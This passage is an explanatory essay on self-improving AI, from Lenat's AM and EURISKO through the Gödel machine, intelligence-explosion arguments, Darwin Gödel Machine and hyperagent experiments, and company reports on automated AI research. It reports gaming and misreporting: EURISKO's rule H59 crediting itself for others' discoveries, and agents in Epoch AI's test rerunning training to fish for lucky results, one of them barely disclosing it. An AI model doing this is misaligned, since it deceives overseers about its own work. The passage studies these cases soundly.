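2. A heuristic looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same size equal. It found one by replacing every item with the same mark, T, so that a list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists "numbers".
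3. AM restricted its operations on lists to these new ones. Joining two of them, for example, is addition.
4. Some numbers, but not all, break down only into a pair of factors, as 7 does into 1 and 7. A heuristic told AM to define a new concept whenever some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another. This gave it the prime numbers.
5. Another heuristic told it to try restricting an operation to an interesting special case. AM restricted addition to primes, found that the results covered the even numbers, and proposed that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

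Lenat's program AM rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, although nobody had given it the concept of primes, let alone the conjecture. But AM had only rediscovered what mathematicians already knew, and Haase points out that Lenat supplied part of the meaning himself when he called a row of Ts a number.

AM's progress then stalled. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute this to its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it had reached. Its original heuristics had worked well for sets, but number theory needed different ones.

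Lenat later gave a less flattering explanation of why AM had worked. It had been making small changes to short pieces of code in LISP, a programming language closely tied to mathematics. For instance, its definition of a set of sets checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Many useful mathematical ideas have short definitions in LISP, so AM often found one. As it built on its own results, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful.

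Haase found another reason. The heuristic that produced numbers could detect only a few kinds of difference between lists, such as the order of their items. Rows of identical Ts don't differ in any of these ways, so the heuristic could do nothing with its result, and it never succeeded again. Haase concluded that a program like this must be able to form new concepts from the ones it has already formed.

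### EURISKO's rules about rules

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts, so they could work on one another. At first the results were terrible. Each heuristic consisted of an "if" part and a "then" part, often more than a page long, and almost any change broke it. Over six years Lenat divided these parts into dozens of smaller ones, each with its own purpose, such as a quick check of whether a rule might be relevant. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful rules again.

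In *EURISKO*, Lenat describes how the program learned a rule about making rules. A heuristic known as H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic was to generalise anything with a good record. EURISKO therefore made a version of H12 with "or" in place of "and" between its conditions. The new version passed the quick check much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Another, never to change the main connective in any part of a concept, was much too broad. EURISKO tested these rules, recorded how they did, and permanently adopted the one about "and" and "or", along with a version of one other.

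EURISKO's most famous success came in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 concepts, such as types of weapon and damage. EURISKO simulated battles between fleets, looked for general rules that would favour the winner's design over the loser's, and used them to guide its next designs. Most human players entered about 20 large ships, each with one huge weapon. EURISKO entered 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost about 5, but after a few more exchanges the opponent had none left.

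EURISKO won the 1981 US national tournament, although neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. One of the heuristics that helped it win again was its own earlier finding that the best choice was usually close to an extreme but not at it.

These wins show that a program can build an ability nobody gave it and reuse it when circumstances change. But EURISKO had help from Lenat, who looked through the results about every 12 hours of its 1,300 hours of running time, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%. Many of the program's discoveries were also loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed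 ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm.

EURISKO was less successful in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics, but it found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought it did best in barely explored fields where it could run its own experiments. For instance, it made useful discoveries in three-dimensional computer chip design, including a simple device that carried out two logical operations at once.

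EURISKO's freedom to change itself also caused trouble. One new heuristic, H59, quickly rose almost to the highest possible rating. Lenat eventually found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. Any safeguard in code that EURISKO could edit would have been vulnerable to the same trick, so he stopped EURISKO from editing a small part of the program. Another heuristic proposed eliminating all machine-made heuristics, and fortunately it was one of the first to be deleted. When EURISKO changed the code that controlled its own operation, it always introduced a bug.

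In *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) distinguish three levels of self-programming. A system can combine its existing actions into new programs, create new basic actions, or change the principles by which it does these things. EURISKO partly reached the third level, since its heuristics governed how it made heuristics. Thórisson and colleagues warn that without good principles to guide it, a system that can change itself is worse off than an ordinary program, because it has more ways to go wrong.

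While working on Cyc, Lenat proposed in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that a program's behaviour changes in kind once it knows enough. Cyc never began to learn mostly on its own, so the project did not settle whether he was right.

### The bootstrap fallacy

After failures like these, many researchers decided that unlimited self-improvement by a machine was a mistaken idea, which they called the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall set out the case for and against this view in 2007. He separated unlimited self-improvement from human-level intelligence. People might build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and it might build another, without either being able to build a more intelligent one. A faster machine also wouldn't necessarily be able to learn more kinds of things.

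No known individual mind improves itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never create even a chimp-level AI, and people learn quickly in childhood and then settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world. This is weak evidence about machines, though, because no animal can inspect its own brain and rewrite it.

Hall's argument from experience was much stronger at the time. After half a century of trying, AI researchers had built only programs that learned from experience within an area fixed in advance, and general programs that "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Language models don't fit this pattern, because a single training method gives them skills in many areas. That removes much of the argument's support, though it doesn't show that a system can keep improving itself without people.

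A more theoretical argument concerns inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learner. Stronger assumptions make a learner faster, but they also narrow what it can learn and make it more likely to get stuck at a solution that no small change improves. On this argument, any learner fast enough to be useful will always be limited. Hall replies that people can acquire new biases through experience, and that a community can try out many biases even if each member is stuck with one. The argument therefore limits only learners that cannot revise their assumptions.

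Hall's positive arguments also vary in strength. He notes that Solomonoff's universal method of prediction can find any regularity in a string of symbols, and that nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations to it. But no computer can run the method itself, and Legg's theorem shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. So this argument gives little reason to think that a small program could improve itself very far in practice.

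Evolution is better evidence. Like AM, it searches, builds something, and then has to search a larger space because there is more to change. By that reasoning, Hall says, it should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, so there must be some way of keeping the search manageable as complexity grows. Hall admits that nobody fully understands how evolution does this, so a programmer can't copy the method.

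He finds the scientific community most compelling. Individual scientists forget things, become set in their ways and die, but science as a whole has no obvious upper limit. It has reached ideas, such as the theory of universal computers, that have nothing to do with the conditions in which human brains evolved. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them.

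This is his best argument, because it rests on a process that has demonstrably kept producing new abilities. But Hall goes too far in concluding that unlimited self-improvement is definitely possible, since science may have a limit it hasn't reached yet. The argument also starts with a human-level machine, which nobody can write, according to the objection. Hall expected any rapid growth to come later than enthusiasts thought, because it would take a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists.

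### A machine that has to prove it first

EURISKO had no reliable way to tell a good change to itself from a bad one. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict solution, the Gödel machine. Its designers give it a starting program, a goal in the form of a quantity to maximise, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its surroundings. While one part of the program works on the task, another searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that

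$$\mathbb{E}[\text{utility if it makes this change now}] > \mathbb{E}[\text{utility if it keeps searching}].$$

The machine has to maximise utility, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for expected value. The right-hand side covers any better change the search might find later, so the machine won't accept a small gain that rules out a larger one. It can rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs. A trick like H59's would fail because adding a name to a list doesn't increase utility.

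The proof requirement also makes the design impractical. The machine could perhaps prove that a faster procedure for sorting a list gives the same results in fewer steps. But to prove that a different way of learning would make it a better novelist, it would need axioms about readers, and nobody can write those. Even with suitable axioms, the search could be hopelessly long. With 50 symbols, there are about $10^{170}$ strings of 100 symbols, and a useful proof about a large program would be far longer. A clever search can skip most of the strings, but the machine would need that search method from the start. Some beneficial changes will also have no proof at all, because any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as Gödel showed.

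Thórisson and colleagues group the Gödel machine with methods that could in principle list every possible program and evaluate each one. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, noted that nobody had implemented it and that it faced large practical obstacles. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine also rewrites itself, but it uses tests instead of proofs.

### Good's explosion and Chalmers's assumption

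Chalmers was mainly interested in an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself. Its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

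The argument needs a way to get beyond human intelligence, which Chalmers says requires an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having babies produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. Copying a brain in software isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution would all be extendible, because people can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or an evolutionary process. Chalmers doubted that direct programming would succeed, but he didn't rule out any of the others. He could therefore expect machines to surpass people even if nobody writes out a finished mind.

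The explosion itself depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, then

$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times \dots \approx 1.21,$$

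and even an infinite number of generations adds only about 21%.

Chalmers's later reply to his critics, also called *The Singularity*, answers an objection of this kind from Drew McDermott, who pointed out that ever-smaller steps approach a limit. Chalmers says his argument requires every step to be at least a certain size. This requirement makes the argument valid but gives no reason to expect steps of that size.

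Some people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers replies that the argument can use a narrower ability, such as programming, provided that better programmers can create still better ones. The explosion would then affect other abilities only if they improved along with programming. He thinks this is more plausible for science than for happiness, and leaves the general question open. That question matters for the objection because a system could become vastly better at programming without becoming good at painting.

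### Why the fish get harder to catch

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that growth like this would probably slow down long before it produced anything so dramatic. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort as at the start.

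A single slow component can also hold back a whole system. If engineers make nine-tenths of a computation instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole computation will run only ten times as fast. Factories, mines and power stations may be such bottlenecks for AI. Thorstad adds that physical limits will eventually constrain progress, and that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

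Thorstad thinks Chalmers provides very little evidence. Chalmers's main example is that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet this allowed him to design a computer while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case, from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Many people may also have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design what he did. Both criticisms seem right.

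The disagreement is easier to see in a formula that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. If a system's design effort is proportional to its intelligence $I$, and $R$ is the difficulty, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{R}.$$

If $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If $R$ rises in proportion to $I$, intelligence grows by the same amount each year, with no explosion. If $R$ falls as $1/I$, the equation becomes $dI/dt = I^2$, and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. Bostrom supported the last possibility by assuming that computers had been doubling in capability with roughly constant effort, but Thorstad's figures for transistors show that the effort was far from constant.

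One of Thorstad's arguments is weaker. He points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Whether growth in intelligence looks explosive depends partly on the scale, as Chalmers also recognised.

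A possible objection to Thorstad is that machines can copy themselves, so the number of researchers could grow along with the difficulty of the research. Thorstad answers that the problems themselves make good ideas scarce, whoever works on them. That is probably true, but it leaves open whether effort or difficulty would grow faster, and neither he nor Chalmers has a measurement that settles this.

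However, a system doesn't need an intelligence explosion to build abilities that nobody gave it. Thorstad disputes sustained growth to many times human intelligence, but he accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

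## What have self-improving systems achieved so far?

AM and EURISKO each went a little beyond what Lenat had given them and then stalled. A system that never stalled would be open-ended, which Hughes and colleagues define as continuing to produce things that are both new and learnable to an observer. In 2024, they found some AI systems that met this definition, but only inside small worlds that people had built.

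Successive versions of AlphaGo kept playing winning moves that professionals thought unlikely, and professionals who studied its play did better against it. But its discoveries were confined to Go. AdA, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, practised the tasks it could learn most from and kept gaining new skills for about a month. Then the novelty began to level off, because the tasks weren't rich enough and the agent's network was too small. Another system, POET, evolved obstacle courses alongside the agents that had to cross them, and sometimes moved an agent to a different course. Some agents eventually crossed courses that direct training could not have prepared them for, because they built on skills learned on other courses. POET will also run out of novelty once its agents can cross every course that its designers' settings allow.

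Language models have the opposite weakness. They cover almost every subject, but in 2024 developers typically trained them on a fixed collection of text. An observer who had learned all the patterns in that collection would find nothing new in the model, though human readers might not notice for a long time because nobody can remember that much text. Hughes and colleagues suggested combining the two kinds of system. A language model would propose variations and judge which ones look interesting, and an open-ended search would keep building on them. AlphaEvolve applies a similar method to other programs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine applies one to its own code.

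### An agent that edits its own code

An AI *agent*, in the sense that matters here, is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it act, for instance by running commands or editing files. The program determines which tools the model has and what happens when an attempt fails. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, described a system whose agents rewrite this program. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change helps. Nobody can prove that about a new search tool, say, because its effect depends on the model's training and on the task. Zhang and colleagues run tests instead:

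1. A search program picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. It favours agents with high scores and agents with few offspring.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test runs and proposes a feature that would have helped.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The search program tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code.
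5. A new agent that runs and can edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The search program discards the rest.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is roughly proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. By this formula, an agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves 30% and has one offspring gets 0.15, so the search is three times as likely to pick the second agent.

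After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, while the first agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and replace a few lines instead of a whole file, to try a task several times, and to have a language model choose the best attempt.

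The archive mattered because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only its best agent would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent replaced the last, one bad change made later improvements harder. When they kept the archive but had the original agent make every change, scores rose early and then the gains tapered off. So part of the improvement came from improved agents making better changes.

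Most of what the agents learned was also useful on another benchmark and with another language model. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had not seen before. When Zhang and colleagues switched both the original agent and the evolved one to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

These are modest gains for a run that took about two weeks. The best agent matched an open-source agent built by hand, but not the best commercial ones. The system improved only the program around the language model, and replacing the model has raised scores much more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that models went from solving a few per cent of SWE-bench to nearly all of it in two years.

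### Editing the improvement procedure

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine get better at changing themselves as they get better at programming, because changing themselves is a programming task. Getting better at writing poems would not make an agent better at editing its own code, and this weakness does not show up in programming tests. The step in which an agent turns its test records into a proposal was also fixed, and people had written it specifically for programming.

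Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed both restrictions in *Hyperagents* (2026). A *hyperagent* is a single program with one part that does the task and another that can change both the first part and itself. They started with a very simple hyperagent, which answered each task with one call to the language model and had little more than the location of its code and its past results to work from when making changes.

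They gave it two tasks at once. In paper review, it had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In robot reward design, it had to write the reward by which a simulated four-legged robot would learn. During development the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to get its body as high as possible. They ran each version five times for 100 rounds, and the middle scores on the final tests were:

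| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with a fixed procedure for making changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates how much the system improved at judging papers, because the starting agent scored zero only for not putting its answers in the required format. According to a note that one hyperagent left for its successors, an earlier version had correctly identified 38% of the accepted papers and 88% of the rejected ones, and was right 63% of the time overall. Since 63% is exactly halfway between the two figures, there must have been about as many accepted papers as rejected ones, and random guessing would have scored about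 0.5. A hand-built reviewing program scored 0.630.

The robot results are more impressive, although many of the starting agent's reward functions also failed simply because they wouldn't run. Rewarding the robot directly for its height scores only 0.348, because it learns to stand tall instead of jumping. The hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump, which it had never needed to do in development. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote rewards that only taught it to stand, but its overall scores were close enough to the hyperagents' that the difference could be chance. On this evidence, hyperagents can replace adapting the system by hand, but it is not clear that they do it better.

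The most interesting test used a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on papers and robots, froze the part that makes changes, and gave it 50 rounds to produce a good grader. Graders again started at 0.0 because of the format. The original change-making part had a median score of 0.0, while the developed one reached 0.630. Transferring only the developed change-making part gave 0.620, while transferring only the part that did the old tasks gave 0.100. Almost all of what carried over was therefore skill at making improvements.

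The hyperagents had written themselves a program for tracking scores over time and a memory for storing conclusions and plans. In one entry they recorded that a recent version accepted 94% of papers because the previous change had overcorrected, and in the next they set out clearer grounds for rejection. EURISKO had also drawn general rules from its mistakes, but with regular help from Lenat.

The advantage mostly disappeared with more time. When Zhang and colleagues had hyperagents edit themselves for 200 rounds on mathematics grading, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting afresh reached 0.610, a difference that could again be chance. The experience saved time, but there is little sign that it raised the score they could eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or accelerating improvement. The language model, the tasks and the scoring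 stayed the same throughout, as did the method of choosing parents in the main runs. A score on a fixed set of tasks can't rise above 100%, so this version could not have stayed open-ended for long.

### A learning rule that nobody wrote

A system can also improve how a neural network learns. In reinforcement learning, people usually write the rule for adjusting the parameters based on experience, as Samuel did for his checkers program.

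In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a machine to find a rule for learning from reward. They replaced the handwritten rule with a second neural network. This network takes in an agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and produces targets towards which the agent should move its predictions and its choice of actions. Many agents learned to play games using these targets, while the training program adjusted the second network so that agents following it would earn more reward. Some of the agents' predictions had no assigned meaning, so this process also had to determine what was useful to predict. On 57 Atari games, the resulting rule beat every rule that people had designed. It also did better than several leading rules on games not used to discover it.

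This is the clearest case of a learning algorithm that was itself learned, and it counts against the idea that people must always write the algorithm. But people chose the games and wrote the procedure that adjusted the second network. A third network could perhaps learn that procedure, but people would then have to write the procedure that adjusted the third. Zhang and colleagues built each of their hyperagents as a single self-editing program to avoid this regress, though the process for choosing parents and tests remained outside the program.

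### What the AI companies report

These experiments are small compared with AI companies' daily use of their models to help build the next ones. By Anthropic's account, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a machine-written summary of a later company filing, puts Claude's share at over 90% in September and the quantity of code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. This fivefold jump within a few months probably reflects how easy code has become to produce more than how fast research is going.

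Anthropic also gives each new model a task closer to research, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In another project, Claude agents looked for ways to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The measure was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 90%, for instance, a method that brought the strong model to 75% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the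 scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Its scale runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for AI that finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without people. At level 4, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at level 4 in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. None was at level 5. Anthropic compiled the index from internal messages and documents, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's own work.

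METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined unpublished data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Even unredacted, much of that evidence was open to several readings, and researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

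Google DeepMind's account is harder to interpret. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. FutureSearch notes that the documentation for DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model lists both of the company's warning thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. But in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His statement and the October report could both be true, because if each advance is harder than the last, as Thorstad argues, AI could do a growing share of the work while the overall pace stays the same.

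OpenAI has published similar figures on how much its researchers use AI. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's July statement that the share of research computing going to AI programming work had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company added that such figures alone don't measure research progress.

In November it released a record of how well its models predict unseen text, in this case its own code, before any further training on tasks and feedback. This is a better measure than lines of code because it concerns the models themselves. METR calculated that the error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although the usual relation between error and computing power would suggest a slowdown. But larger computers and human ideas also reduce the error, so its fall doesn't show how much AI contributed.

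### Research without a score to climb

Most successes so far involve a number the system can try to increase. Much research has no such number, so somebody has to decide which idea is worth pursuing and when the evidence is good enough.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with the questions from two unpublished papers, so the agent they tested couldn't look up the answers. One was about how far people can control the personas of language models, and the other was about how a model for tables of data could detect that new data differ from the old. The researchers gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the unpublished papers then scored the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from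 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned those ideas after weak tests on small or invented data sets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, which didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. One author called that conclusion "a huge leap".

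AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that training agents on the verdicts of a reliable AI reviewer might help. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewer could recognise a good one.

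Two papers are a very small sample, and the markers knew that an AI had written them. The team also acknowledges, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that it is known for a particular position in the debate on self-improvement. To its credit, the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and got nearly all the same failures.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that relied less on judgement. The agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that they hadn't seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not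 improve performance.

Both agents also made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from lucky ones. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final account mentioned them only in passing. Kirgis and colleagues found no such behavior in their agents, which had no single score to raise and were, if anything, too quick to abandon a favorable result.

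Two newer models had probably been trained on the human paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reconstructing the paper's method. Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole problem. Newer models may well do better. In mathematics that same year, Claude could keep working on the Riemann hypothesis until a proof checker accepted every step, but no such checker exists for a research paper.

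### Who sets the goals and the tests?

In each of these cases, people decided what the system should achieve and how to tell whether it had:

| Case | What the system could change | Who set the goal | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | Researchers | Programming tests |
| Hyperagents | Its code, including its way of improving | Researchers | Conference decisions, a simulator and expert grades |
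| Discovered learning rule | How agents learn | Researchers | Rewards in games |
| Claude's supervision project | Ideas and experiments | Anthropic staff | A scoring method written by people |
| Kirgis and colleagues' test | Ideas, experiments and the paper | The original authors | The same authors |
| Epoch AI's test | A training method | Epoch AI | Performance measures and human checks |

But people often had to supply little. For mathematics grading, Zhang and colleagues used an existing collection of problems, with reference solutions, grading guidelines and answers that experts had already marked. The hyperagents wrote the grading program themselves. People still had to say what a good answer looks like, but unlike XCON's maintainers, who had to write rules for each new component, they didn't have to write a procedure for recognising one.

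Some systems set part of their own work. AdA chose what to practise, and POET made its own obstacle courses, though from kinds that people had defined. Zhang and colleagues report preliminary results in which hyperagents also modified the method of choosing parents. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a November 2026 benchmark in which agents develop their own measures of success as well as their own experiments. It reports that the benchmark consists of 25 research challenges with 12 hours of computing, and that all five models fell below the target.

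How much this matters depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Anthropic argues that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. It says agents are already good at that work, so progress would speed up even if people chose the direction and left nearly everything else to agents. Kirgis and colleagues expect faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not the broad self-improvement that people predict. They say they don't know how much of the leading companies' work depends on open-ended questions, and neither they nor Anthropic have measured it.

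People control the tests partly by choice. Lenat had to prevent EURISKO from changing some of its own code after one rule, H59, began assigning itself credit for other rules' discoveries. Epoch AI's agents exploited luck even though they couldn't alter the scoring. Zhang and colleagues also kept their tests fixed partly for safety, though they recognised that this limits how far the system can improve.

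People also have limited time to check results. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. In response, employees have built tools to monitor the agents.

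## Could the whole design still be written out, by people or by AI?

Self-improving agents can rewrite the code around a language model, but most of the model's abilities lie in parameters that nobody wrote. Some people think this is the wrong way to build a general intelligence and that somebody will have to write out the design. The physicist David Deutsch holds this view for philosophical reasons. Others want readable programs because they expect them to be safer.

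### Deutsch's missing theory

In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch held that artificial general intelligence must be possible, because a computer could in principle emulate a brain. But he thought the field had made no progress in sixty years because researchers didn't understand what they were trying to program. His argument goes roughly like this:

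1. People create new explanations, such as that apples fall because space-time is curved. Apes and existing programs don't.
2. As Popper held, people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Experience can show that a guess is wrong, but it doesn't supply the guess.
3. Nobody can specify this ability by listing the right outputs.
4. So programmers need a theory of how people create explanations before they can write a program that does it. Rewarding a machine for good behaviour is no substitute.

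*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong thread, includes his example of a program meant to find a new explanation of dark matter. If the programmers list the explanations they would accept, none will be new, because the programmers will already have thought of them. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applied similar reasoning to training. He wrote that a general intelligence has "no specifiable functionality", so developers will have to stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Unlike a program built only to win, a person playing chess can decide halfway through that an interesting position matters more than winning, or invent a different game.

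Deutsch thought the missing theory might be a single idea, since whatever separates human minds from apes' must fit into the relatively few differences in their DNA. A commenter replied that intelligence might need four ingredients and apes might have three of them, in which case the fourth could be small but useless without the other three.

Evolution produced people without any theory, so Deutsch's conclusion that programmers need the theory first doesn't follow. He accepts that evolution is the only known case of thought arising. He objects to repeating it in a simulation because that would cause vast suffering, which is a good reason not to try it but doesn't show that it would fail.

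Trained systems are another problem for him. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write programs that play games, including the strategy game Civilization. In one session, five settlers each disappeared a turn after being built. The agent guessed that enemies were killing them and added escorts, which failed twice. Then it found in a log that the game was disbanding the settlers for lack of food. It dropped its explanation, changed its building rule to require spare food, and replayed the same game to check whether a new settler survived. In the two Civilization sessions that Huang and Xiao reread in full, about a quarter of such investigations ended with the agent revising or rejecting its own explanation.

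This is conjecture and criticism on a small scale, and nobody had to write a theory of either into the model. The finished program still won only 2 of its 16 test games, so sound reasoning about settlers was not enough to make a good player. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are far greater achievements. But Deutsch could reply that a proof checker is the kind of fixed test he had in mind, and that people chose most of the problems.

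Deutsch cares a great deal about who chooses the problem. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test in which a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity and explains how it did so and why it picked that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument, because GPT-8 would presumably be a trained model, and if it could pass, nobody would need to write down a theory of explanation first.

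### Code that people can read

A proposal on LessWrong, called constructability, would have AI write the design. Instead of training an ever larger network, a language model would build a capable system out of ordinary code:

1. People or the language model write a simple working program. It may include small trained networks for narrow jobs, as long as people can understand each one.
2. The model proposes a feature or a correction as a pull request, which is a change that others review before it becomes part of the code.
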